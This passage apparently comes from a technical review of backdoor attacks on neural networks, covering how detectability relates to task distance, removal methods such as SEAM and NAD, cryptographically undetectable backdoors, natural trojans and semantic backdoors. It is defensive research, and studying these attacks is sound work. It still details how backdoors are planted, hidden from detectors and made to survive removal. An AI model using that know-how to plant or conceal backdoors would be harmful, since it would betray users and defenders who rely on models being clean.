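The models in the first group answered questions about a text. The programme had originally accepted only backdoored models with an F1 score above 0.75 on triggered inputs. This score served as the success rate and measures how closely the answers match those the attacker wants. The new test used models that had missed this threshold, most of them with scores between 0.1 and 0.4 and none above 0.6. On ordinary questions, these models performed about as well as those accepted earlier. The researchers reran every detector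 submitted up to March 2024 on the new models. The median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, so the weak backdoors were almost as easy to find as the strong ones.

The second group was large language models. The original threshold was a 95% success rate for every trigger, and in 12 models every trigger fell below it. Four detectors had achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the original models. Their results on the 12 weaker models varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether large models differ from small ones in this respect or whether a few unusual cases lowered the scores.

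It is unclear what task distance predicts for weak backdoors. If a trigger works on only a third of the intended inputs, the backdoor region shrinks and the unnormalised distance should fall. But $\alpha/\beta$ averages over the inputs on which the attack works, and on those inputs the outputs may differ from a benign model's as much as they would with a reliable backdoor, so $\alpha/\beta$ may not fall. The question-answering result is consistent with this second possibility, although Reese and colleagues did not measure the distance.

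### An experiment that could decide

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the relation between task distance and detectability. Tang's team added no new data in the TrojAI report, and Zhu and colleagues' paper shares four authors with the original.

Repeating the original experiment with more models would not help much, because the possible causes would still be correlated. A more useful test would compare groups of backdoored models in which those causes vary independently.

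| Group | Normalised task distance | Difference in outputs on triggered inputs | Trigger effective radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | High | High |
| B | High | High | Low |
| C | High | Low | Low |
| D | Low | Low | Low |

Group A would contain ordinary patch backdoors. Group B would contain backdoors that respond only to a nearly exact copy of the trigger. In group C, the backdoored and benign models would give similar probabilities on triggered inputs, but such inputs would be very rare in nature, as in the road-sign example with $\kappa = 1{,}000$. Group D would be like group C, except that triggered inputs would plausibly occur in nature.

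If detection difficulty depends mainly on the radius, detection should become much harder from A to B and then stay about the same. If it depends mainly on the difference in outputs, the main increase in difficulty should come between B and C. The result would support the full normalised distance, including the claim about how often triggered inputs occur, only if the main increase comes between C and D. The answer may differ between detectors, so results should be reported separately for each detector as well as for the best one.

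The researchers would have to measure the radius and match it across B, C and D, because similar outputs tend to reduce it. They would also need similar success rates and similar behaviour on ordinary inputs in all four groups, to rule out the other explanation for TSA's results. Training each group at several values of $\beta$ would show whether $\alpha$ or $\alpha/\beta$ is the better predictor. A team with no stake in TSA should choose the detectors before seeing any results, and include some that learn from labelled models, because such detectors changed the outcome both in the original experiment and in the competition.

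## Task similarity and the removal of backdoors

Removing a backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger stops working while clean accuracy stays high. A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can retrain the model on triggered inputs with their correct labels. Even without knowing the trigger, a defender can treat any suspect model, for example by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) on clean data.

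Tang and colleagues argue that a small task distance makes a backdoor hard to remove as well as detect. But most theory about removal uses a different kind of similarity, based on the directions in which training on two datasets changes a network's weights. Tasks that are similar by one measure may not be similar by the other.

### Overlap and residual

A network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way, but for small changes in the weights a linear approximation works. The neural tangent kernel approximation has this form:

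$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, w_0) + \phi(x) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

Here $w_0$ are the current weights and $w$ are the new ones. The gradient $\phi(x)$ lists how strongly the output for $x$ responds to each weight. Training on one input moves the weights along that input's gradient, which also changes the output for a second input unless the two gradients are at right angles.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, a paper partly by the same researchers as *Gradient Shaping*, use this approximation to measure forgetting. Suppose a trained model continues its training on inputs $X_T$ with labels $y_T$. The total squared change in its outputs on another set of inputs, $X$, is

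$$\Delta(X) = \left\lVert \phi(X)\,\phi(X_T)^\top \left[\phi(X_T)\,\phi(X_T)^\top + \lambda I\right]^{-1} \tilde{y} \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad \tilde{y} = y_T - f(X_T)$$

Each row of $\phi(X)$ is the gradient for one input, and the constant $\lambda$ limits how far the weights move. The product $\phi(X)\,\phi(X_T)^\top$ measures the overlap between the gradients for $X$ and those for $X_T$. The residual $\tilde{y}$ is the difference between the new labels and the model's existing outputs. If either the overlap or the residual is zero, the model forgets nothing. Zhu and colleagues call the overlap "task similarity", but it compares two sets of inputs inside one network and does not account for how often those inputs occur.

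With one training input, one test input, gradients of equal length and $\lambda = 0$, fine-tuning changes the test output by the residual times the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Suppose a backdoored model gives "speed limit" a score of 0.98 on a genuine speed-limit sign and 0.95 on a triggered stop sign, and the cosine is 0.5. If the defender fine-tunes on the genuine sign with its correct label, the residual is 0.02, so the triggered sign's score rises from 0.95 to 0.96. If the defender instead labels the genuine sign "stop", the target score for "speed limit" becomes 0, so the residual is −0.98 and the triggered sign's score falls to 0.46.

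### Forgetting and recovery in SEAM

In SEAM, the method from *Selective Amnesia*, the defender gives every image in a small clean set a random wrong label, picks new wrong labels for each pass, and trains until the model's accuracy collapses to a set threshold, which is 20% for a model with ten classes. The defender then trains on other clean images with correct labels until the model regains 97% of its original accuracy.

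Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the first step on a network trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2,500 of which carried a polygon trigger. The network had a clean accuracy of 92% and an ASR of 99%. In each run, they then trained it for one pass over 1,000 clean images, which took only about four weight updates. They mislabeled 100 of these images in the first run, 200 in the second, and so on up to all 1,000. As the number of wrong labels rose, clean accuracy and the ASR both fell almost to zero, the ASR slightly faster.

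According to their theory, the more a set of inputs overlaps with the recovery data, the more the recovery step changes the network's outputs on those inputs. Ordinary test images overlap strongly with the recovery data, so clean accuracy returns. Triggered images from a dissimilar backdoor overlap little with it, so the attack success rate should stay low. If a backdoor's triggered images overlap strongly with clean ones, the backdoor should return along with the primary task.

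This argument has a gap, because the forgetting step depends on the same overlap. In the road-sign example, the genuine sign has a score of 0 after the first step. Restoring its correct label therefore has a residual of 1, which raises the triggered sign's score from 0.46 to 0.96, the same score it would have after fine-tuning alone. With a cosine of 0.1, the first step would have lowered the score only to 0.85, so the model would never have forgotten the backdoor. If the gradients stay fixed and both steps fit the same inputs exactly, SEAM and fine-tuning always give the same result.

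SEAM's two steps use different images, so their tasks may differ somewhat, but its success more likely comes from the wrong labels, which change the network enough to change its gradients. Measurements on one network support this explanation. The forgetting step preserved much of the early layers and changed later layers more the closer they were to the output. Recovery could then reuse the early features without rebuilding the path from the trigger to the target label.

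### How well SEAM works

Zhu and colleagues measure success by fidelity, which is clean accuracy minus the ASR after treatment, divided by the original clean accuracy. They tested two attacks and four network designs on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10. The forgetting set was 0.1% the size of the training set, and the recovery set was 10%. SEAM lowered the ASR from almost 100% to at most 3.67%, and fidelity was always above 95%.

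The method's advantage is largest when clean data is scarce. The table gives the fidelity on CIFAR-10 for one attack. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image as the copy.

| Clean data, relative to the training set | SEAM | NAD | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.21% | 81.24% | 44.29% |
| 1% | 89.04% | 56.35% | n/a |
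| 0.1% | 85.04% | 18.61% | n/a |

Fine-tuning was a weak baseline in this comparison because it changed only the last two layers, but continuing the training did no better, with a fidelity of 40.11%. On thousands of TrojAI image and text models, SEAM averaged about 90% fidelity using clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set, and it took less than a minute per model.

The researchers also tested attacks that might survive the treatment, this time with a recovery set of 1%. A consistent-label attack kept an ASR of 7% to 9%. Adaptive-Blend, which makes the hidden features of triggered inputs hard to separate from those of ordinary inputs, kept an ASR of about 22%, down from 98%. This fits the prediction about similar backdoors, because the hidden features are also the gradient of a label's score with respect to that label's weights in the last layer. Similar features therefore mean more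 gradient overlap in that layer. But one such attack is only modest support for the prediction.

An attacker who can contaminate the recovery data does better. One triggered image among about 5,000 lowered the average fidelity from 98.2% to 95.2%, and 50 triggered images lowered it to 65%.

Zhu and colleagues say that SEAM suppresses a backdoor without fully removing it. To see whether an attacker could revive the backdoor, they fine-tuned SEAM-treated models on 10,000 images, some with the trigger. When more than 4% of the images carried the trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) returned to at least 89%. This does not prove that a dormant backdoor had survived, because about 400 triggered images might teach a benign model the same behaviour. Fine-tuning benign models on the same images would show how much of the rise in ASR comes from new learning.

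### Orthogonality and linearity

In 2024, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, looked for properties that explain why defences fail. They noticed that a network usually learns a backdoor within about ten passes through the training data, long before it has finished learning the ordinary classes. They therefore treat the backdoor as an earlier task and the ordinary classes as a later one. If $w_b$ and $w_c$ are the weights after the first and second stages, the linear approximation gives, for a triggered input $x_b$,

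$$f(x_b, w_c) = f(x_b, w_b) + \phi(x_b) \cdot (w_c - w_b)$$

When the change in weights is orthogonal to $\phi(x_b)$, the last term is zero and training on benign data leaves the backdoor intact. In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, a model trained for ten epochs on poisoned data and then for 100 on benign data alone still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

To measure orthogonality, they average the loss gradient over a batch of 1,024 clean inputs and over a batch of triggered inputs, then calculate the angle between the two averages. They count an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal. This is a loose standard, since the cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34, while two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart.

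Linearity is a score for the neurons that respond most to triggered inputs. It measures how well a linear function predicts the change in their output when random noise is added to their input. A score of 1 means a perfect fit.

The experiments tested 14 attacks against a range of defences. For eight of the attacks on CIFAR-10, the table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, that remained after each of four removal methods. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the model. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to perturbation. WaNet uses image warping as its trigger, and Lira uses a second network to generate almost invisible triggers.

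| Attack | Angle | Linearity | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Lira | 72.8° | 1.00 | 60.4 | 100 | 21.7 | 2.0 |
| Blend | 72.6° | 1.00 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| SIG | 72.2° | 0.77 | 79.1 | 96.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Colour filter | 62.4° | 0.82 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
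| Reflection | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 94.3 | 27.0 |
| Composite | 43.0° | 0.68 | 91.3 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 52.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removal methods fail against attacks with low orthogonality. A large angle suggests that separate groups of neurons handle the two tasks, so a defender can delete or overwrite one group without harming the other. The composite attack, whose trigger consists of ordinary image features, has by far the smallest angle and resists all four methods.

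The other attacks fit less well. The colour filter and Reflection have nearly the same angle, yet every method removes the colour filter and none fully removes Reflection. Lira looks almost as orthogonal as BadNets, but NAD has no effect on it. Over the 13 attacks with a measured angle, the correlation between the angle and the ASR remaining after SEAM is −0.88, but it shrinks to −0.58 without the composite attack. For NAD, the correlation over all 13 is only −0.41. The result for Reflection also conflicts with *Selective Amnesia*, in which SEAM reduced that attack's ASR to about 2% on the same dataset. The two teams may have used different versions of the attack or different amounts of clean data.

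Low linearity should, in theory, defeat detectors that look for a flat boundary between triggered and ordinary inputs. Four methods for finding triggered inputs in a dataset all missed Reflection, and three of the four missed the composite attack. But all four caught most or all of the inputs triggered by SIG, even though SIG has a lower linearity than Reflection. A classifier that takes a model's weights as input had an AUC of 1.00 for patches, 0.84 for blended triggers and 0.62 for warping. Warping has the lowest linearity of the three, as the theory predicts, but patches and blended triggers have nearly the same linearity, so something else must explain their different AUCs.

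In the theory, orthogonality lets a backdoor survive clean training, yet it is also supposed to make the backdoor easier to remove. Both can be true when a defence does more than train on clean data, as pruning and SEAM do.

The direction of the change also matters, but the formula for forgetting omits it by squaring the change. Clean training should push the prediction for a triggered stop sign back towards "stop" if the sign shares gradients mainly with ordinary stop signs, but should reinforce the attacker's label if it shares them mainly with speed-limit signs. Composite triggers may last so well because training on clean data keeps reinforcing the features they consist of.

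### Small task distance and fine-tuning

Tang and colleagues' claim that low-distance backdoors resist fine-tuning depends on this inequality:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \geq \frac{\alpha}{\beta} \sqrt{mL}$$

Here $\delta$ collects the differences between the backdoored and the benign model's outputs on $m$ inputs with $L$ labels. The researchers interpret a small $\delta$ as little forgetting and conclude that fine-tuning works less well when the distance is small. But the inequality, like the lemma on weights from which they derive it, gives only a lower limit, so a small distance is necessary for little forgetting but does not guarantee it. The lemma's error also carries over to the printed limit.

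The distance $\delta$ between the two models is how far fine-tuning would have to move the outputs to restore benign behaviour. It does not measure how far fine-tuning actually moves them, which depends on overlap and residual. A small distance could therefore make removal easier. If a backdoored model with two labels gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.55 on triggered stop signs, lowering that probability by 0.06 is enough to restore the label "stop", whereas the same reduction from 0.95 would leave the label unchanged.

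Tang and colleagues support the claim with further arguments, but not with a removal experiment. They point out that retraining on a reconstructed trigger fails if the defender cannot reconstruct it, which is plausible for any backdoor that evades trigger inversion. They also consider distillation, which trains a new model on the old model's outputs. High-temperature distillation softens those outputs and may filter out a backdoor that produces overconfident predictions, but the new model could still learn one whose predictions were never confident.

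A defender can reject uncertain predictions. On MNIST, rejecting every prediction with a confidence below 0.8 lowered a benign model's accuracy from 99.35% to 98.61%. Tang and colleagues consider this loss too large, especially for harder tasks. Some users might accept it, and the threshold would block a backdoor whose predictions have a confidence of 0.55.

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues offer an indirect test. BadNets, SIG, the composite attack and the attack with a separate trigger for each image all have a normalised task distance close to the maximum on CIFAR-10. If the two teams' versions are comparable, SEAM should remove all four about equally well based on task distance, but the remaining ASR ranged from 0.1% to 52.4%. The composite attack was the hardest to remove despite having the maximum distance, so a backdoor can resist removal without a small task distance.

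Another experiment lowered the backdoored model's confidence on triggered inputs, which should also reduce $S$, the difference in labels. For a patch trigger, average confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.68 and the angle from 78.6 to 66.4 degrees. The ASR after NAD rose from 1.8% to 17.8%, and after fine-pruning from 3.7% to 13.8%. These results give the claim some support, but removal still worked most of the time, and the effect was much weaker for blended and warping triggers. Patches are so rare in nature that the full task distance probably stayed near its maximum. So nobody has yet tested removal on backdoors known to have a small task distance.

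Restricting a patch backdoor to one source class reduced the angle further, to about 50 degrees. NAD left an ASR of 43.1% for one pair of classes, but about 12% for two other pairs with similar angles. The choice of classes seems to matter in a way that neither measure of similarity captures.

### Other triggers that still work

All these results measure removal by testing the original trigger. Abad and colleagues show why this can be misleading. They average the difference in hidden features between triggered and clean images to find the direction in which the trigger shifts the features. For each image, they then search for a small change other than the trigger that shifts the features the same way and makes the model return the target label.

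On CIFAR-10, BAN, a defence that fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, reduced the original triggers' attack success rate to between 8% and 21%, but the newly found triggers still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After NAD, the original triggers succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and the new ones 63% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the new triggers with correct labels did not help much either. For three of the four attacks, those triggers still worked more than 95% of the time.

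It is less certain that the new triggers use the old backdoor. The search may change each pixel by up to 32/255 and computes a separate pattern for every image, much like a search for adversarial examples. On untreated models, a search that ignored the feature direction also reached the target label for more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images in three of the four attacks. The baseline that Abad and colleagues describe for benign models uses only the original triggers, which work at chance level. A fairer baseline would run the same image-by-image search on benign models. A single new pattern that worked on many images would also be stronger evidence, but the researchers leave that to future work.

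A low ASR on the known trigger does not prove that a model is safe. Reese and colleagues similarly concluded at the end of TrojAI that the methods they tested can reduce the threat, but that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance remains unsolved, and a defender cannot be certain that a treated model is clean.

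## Undetectable backdoors and naturally occurring triggers

Cryptographers have proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors. These are a hard case for the theory of task distance because detection fails even when the distance is large, as it is when the trigger makes the model label almost every input differently from a benign model. Naturally occurring triggers are the reverse case, since a benign model sometimes responds to a small pattern as a backdoored one would, although nobody tampered with it and its task distance is zero.

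### A game between a challenger and a detector

Cryptographers define undetectability through a game. In the version used by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, it has three steps:

1. A challenger draws a clean classifier at random from an agreed collection and tosses a coin.
2. If the coin lands heads, the challenger hands over the classifier unchanged. If it lands tails, the challenger plants a backdoor in it first.
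3. The detector examines the classifier and guesses how the coin landed.

The detector's advantage measures how far it does better than guessing:

$$\text{advantage} = \lvert 2 \Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1 \rvert$$

Tang and colleagues measured detectability on this scale, but they took the best of six detectors, while a proof of undetectability has to cover every detector of a given kind.

Backdoored and clean models are computationally indistinguishable if the advantage of every efficient detector shrinks towards zero as the models grow. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Statistical indistinguishability is stricter because it also covers detectors with unlimited computing time. The best such detector has an advantage equal to the total variation distance between the two distributions of models, not between the two tasks.

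The result also depends on the detector's access to the network. A black-box detector can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box detector can read all the weights.

### What the theorems cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues began this line of work in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their first theorem shows that an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that a slight alteration to any input changes its label, yet no efficient black-box detector can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the theorem holds under the weakest assumption in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

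Goldwasser and colleagues also proved white-box results for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights. For random Fourier feature networks, they assumed that a lattice problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. For random ReLU networks, they assumed that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that, with the lattice-based backdoor, someone who does not know the secret can efficiently produce even stronger adversarial examples than the attacker can, so the backdoor gives the attacker no special power.

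Choudhary and colleagues extended the white-box result to the image classifiers that people actually use, as long as they end in fully connected layers. Their theorem also relies on sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of random vectors contains a faint hidden pattern. Either the vectors are pure noise, or they vary slightly more in one secret direction $v$:

$$y_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d) \quad \text{or} \quad y_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d + \theta\, v v^\top)$$

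Each vector has $d$ coordinates, $\theta$ is the amount of extra variation, and only $k$ coordinates of $v$ are non-zero. In the experiments, $k$ was the square root of $d$, rounded down, so $d = 512$ gives $k = 22$. There are about $10^{38}$ ways to choose the 22 coordinates, which is too many to try, and the assumption is that no efficient shortcut exists when $\theta$ is small enough.

By the theorem, an efficient detector whose advantage did not shrink towards zero could also solve sparse PCA. The detector may be given all the weights, the data distribution and the attack algorithm, but not the trigger, the target label or the attacker's random numbers.

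*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* proves a limit on all detectors, regardless of computing time, for a narrower class of networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that reduces $n$ input values to $m$. The later layers must not stretch or shrink the differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is then at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

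A simple test that sums the squared weights in the first layer comes close to this limit. The backdoor slightly lowers this sum. With $n = 3{,}000$ and $m = 30$, the sum averages 90,000 in an honestly trained model and about 89,970 in a backdoored one, but its standard deviation is about 424, so the test would be right about 51.4% of the time.

This backdoor, which has no target label, lets the attacker turn any input into a different one with almost the same output. If certain lattice problems are hard, nobody else can efficiently find even one such pair of inputs. The attacker could use the backdoor to make the model give nearly the same output for two inputs that should get different outputs.

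| Result | Models covered | What the detector sees | Assumption for undetectability | Detectors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Secure digital signatures | Efficient ones |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Random Fourier feature networks | All weights | Continuous learning with errors | Efficient ones |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | All weights | Sparse PCA | Efficient ones |
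| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers ending in fully connected layers | All weights | Sparse PCA | Efficient ones |
| *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* | Networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights | None | All |

If a backdoor is statistically undetectable, honest and backdoored models have nearly the same distribution, so any property that all backdoored models share must also hold for nearly all honest ones. Nearly all honest networks of this type therefore also have pairs of inputs that produce almost the same output, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing where to find them. By the same reasoning, an attacker could plant a statistically undetectable backdoor with a target label only if nearly all honest models already had a trigger that worked just as well.

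### A large distance without detection

Choudhary and colleagues tested their backdoor on three network designs and three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the trigger made a small backdoored convolutional network assign 99.5% of images to the target label, compared with 0.3% for a clean reference model. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 24/255. Nobody has estimated the task distance of these models, but by Tang and colleagues' formula, the normalised distance should be close to its maximum, as it is for an ordinary patch, because natural photographs almost never contain the trigger's exact pattern.

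A small normalised distance still guarantees that a backdoored model's outputs on triggered inputs are close to a benign model's on average, but a large distance guarantees much less. When the distance is large because the labels differ, the two models disagree on some inputs, but finding those inputs may be too hard for any efficient algorithm. Detectability therefore cannot equal normalised distance for every backdoor, even though the two were almost equal for the six attacks in the 2022 experiments.

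The theorem by Choudhary and colleagues applies as the layers become very wide, but it gives no specific width at which the advantage falls below, say, 0.1. Real networks may be too small. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the backdoor lowered the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.3% to 85.2%, while the clean reference model stayed at 94.3%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and a defender who knew what accuracy to expect would have caught many of these models. A vision transformer lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points, so this test would work less well on it.

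Three existing detectors did poorly. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE, which looks for triggers in the hidden features, and 0.21 for UNICORN, which searches both inputs and features. The overall average was 0.12. Random guessing would average above the 0 that the researchers use as a baseline, because advantage is an absolute value and each test used only ten backdoored and ten clean models. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16. The results are thus consistent with no detection, although tests on so few models could also have missed a moderate ability to detect the backdoor.

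A more basic objection concerns the clean models in the game. Ordinary training doesn't produce weights with a known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding random noise to some of a trained model's weights. The backdoored model contains the same kind of noise plus the hidden pattern. They prove that the noise rarely changes a label and conclude that any detector that flags the backdoored model must also flag clean ones. But these clean models contain the added noise, and an honest supplier would have no reason to distribute them. A detector that recognised the noise would flag both the backdoored models and the noisy clean ones, and still pass ordinary models. The theorem does not rule out such a detector, and the researchers didn't test whether the noise is noticeable.

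The theorem therefore applies only if the defender has to accept noisy models as benign. Other undetectable backdoors depend on similar conditions. The statistical result requires honest models to have a random first layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes a 2024 method that hides backdoors in a broad class of networks by scrambling their program code, but the method works only if honest models also contain scrambled code.

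An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers on clean data equal to 1% of the training set. After 20 passes, the attack success rate had fallen from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on SVHN and from 75.0% to 4.9% for the convolutional network on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, it stayed above 99% for both the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor also can't tell whether fine-tuning has removed it.

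### Lattice results from 2026

The guarantees in these theorems hold only if their assumptions do, and AI systems made progress on some related problems in 2026. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many-dimensional space, and a typical hard problem is finding the shortest step from one point to another. Structured lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes encryption faster, while unstructured lattices lack this pattern.

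In November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on either type. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The backdoor theorems use problems about random real numbers that are hard as long as unstructured-lattice problems are hard. The new algorithm therefore does not seem to affect the theorems, although the group did not discuss backdoors.

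A separate series of attacks builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a document written by ChatGPT under Smart's direction, derives one such attack, which depends on a theorem from other recent papers. With the other quantities fixed, its running time is about

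$$2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

It also covers extensions to lattice problems without this structure. Even if these extensions run equally fast, the main theorem on statistically undetectable backdoors would be unaffected, because it assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. A version for networks whose first layer has a single output needs the stronger assumption that lattice problems are subexponentially hard, which usually means that no algorithm solves them in time $2^{n^\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. For large $n$, the new attack is slower than this for every $\varepsilon$ below 1, so it would not break this version either.

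If the lattice assumptions failed, backdoors in random Fourier feature networks might become detectable. The statistically undetectable backdoors would stay hidden, because that part of the proof needs no assumption, but people other than the attacker might be able to find the same kind of input pairs.

The hardness of sparse PCA follows from the planted clique conjecture, which is unrelated to lattices. The conjecture concerns networks in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of nodes is linked. Someone may have added a group of $k$ nodes that are all linked to one another, and the task is to tell whether this happened. In a network of a million nodes, chance alone produces fully linked groups of fewer than 40, so checking every combination would reveal an added group of 100. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect groups much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, which is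 1,000 in this example. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), nobody has found such an algorithm despite decades of work, and researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail.

The conjecture still gives weaker protection than a good encryption scheme. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that known algorithms for sparse PCA are fast enough to rule out the extremely small advantages that cryptographers normally require.

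### Triggers that nobody planted

The control tests by Choudhary and colleagues also show that a trigger can work without a backdoor. When they applied their triggers to untouched models, the convolutional networks trained on SVHN assigned 28.6% of the images to the target label. For the vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the average was 18.6%, with a standard deviation of 35.5 points over ten models. With a spread this large, the trigger must have worked on many images in a few models and on very few in the others. The attackers had computed each trigger from the model's early layers, so some triggers probably exploited something the model had already learned.

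In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues called a trigger of this type a natural trojan. Natural trojans are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 natural trojans in 56 normally trained models from the internet. These resembled most of the known types of planted backdoor. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of them.

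Detection doesn't require any task distance. If a model has a natural trojan, trigger inversion may find the trigger and report a backdoor, even though the model learned only the primary task. This is a false alarm for an investigator who wants to know whether the supplier planted a backdoor, but not for a buyer who wants a safe model, since an attacker could discover the natural trigger and use it.

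Tang and colleagues' definition excludes natural triggers by comparing the suspect model with a benign one, but one benign model may not be enough. Two benign models trained on the same data from different random starting weights may have different natural triggers. A pattern that works on only one of them would then look planted. Trigger inversion needs no comparison model because it assumes that benign models have no trigger as small as a planted one, but natural trojans show that this assumption can fail.

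### The same data with two histories

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the training data, no detector can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs there naturally.

Suppose 500 of the 5,000 airplane photographs in a training set have the same small watermark in one corner. An aviation enthusiast who marks every picture may have taken them, or an attacker may have added the watermark and left the correct labels unchanged. The two training sets could be identical, in which case they would produce the same model, which might classify a watermarked automobile as an airplane. A detector that receives only the data and the model must return the same output in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

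The task distance also depends on how the watermark got into the data. If the watermark occurs naturally, the primary task already includes it and the distance is zero. If an attacker added it, the primary task excludes it and the distance is positive. Nobody can calculate the distance from the model and its training data alone, because neither shows what the data would have been without an attacker.

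Existing defences deal with this by relying on assumptions that are often unstated. Activation clustering, for example, assumes that a class without triggered inputs does not split into two clear groups, but photographs of airplanes on the ground and in the air might. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is strong if adding one more training example with the feature greatly changes the model's predictions for other examples with it. They prove that their method finds the poisoned examples when this assumption holds. The method would pick out the wrong examples if a natural watermark were a stronger feature than the attacker's trigger.

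Pichler and colleagues proved that no detector can work against every possible attack unless there are very few possible inputs, so anyone designing a detector has to assume something about the attacker.

### Semantic backdoors

In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is an ordinary input unrelated to the classifier's task, rather than an added pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier also trained to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse". The attacker's only change is to add these unaltered pictures to the training set.

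No trigger function $A(x)$ turns a picture of a horse or an automobile into a picture of fruit, so Tang and colleagues' formula does not apply directly. But one can still calculate the total variation distance between the original training data and the poisoned data. A group such as fruit and vegetables adds 2,500 training pictures to the original 50,000. If none of these pictures would occur in the primary task, the distance is $2{,}500/52{,}500 \approx 0.048$. This is about five times the task distance of the patch attack on CIFAR-10, an attack that every detector in the 2022 experiments found easily.

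Most existing detectors nevertheless miss semantic backdoors. Berta and colleagues measured detection with Youden's $J$, the share of poisoned models a detector flags plus the share of clean models it passes, minus 1. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, $J$, like detectability, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, but it is negative when a detector does worse than chance. Semantic backdoors have no small trigger for K-ARM to find, and it scored 0.36 on normally trained CIFAR-10 models and 0 on Imagenette, a set of ten classes of larger photographs. A data-free version of TND classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean.

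The same researchers designed a detector for an unusual situation in which a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and asks a company to train a classifier. The authority supplies the data and knows the training method, so it can train its own models for comparison. In most experiments it trains 14 clean models and 14 with semantic backdoors of its own choice, which differ from the company's.

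The authority then measures how far the company's model lies from each clean model. It runs both models on the same set of inputs and compares their logits, the scores for each class before the model turns them into probabilities. If the two lists of scores for an input are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the distance for that input is

$$1 - \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1 \rVert \, \lVert z_2 \rVert}$$

This value is 0 when the scores have the same proportions. The distance between two models is the standard deviation of these values over all the inputs. The authority takes the median distance between the company's model and the clean models, and flags the company's model if that median exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using the clean and poisoned models it trained.

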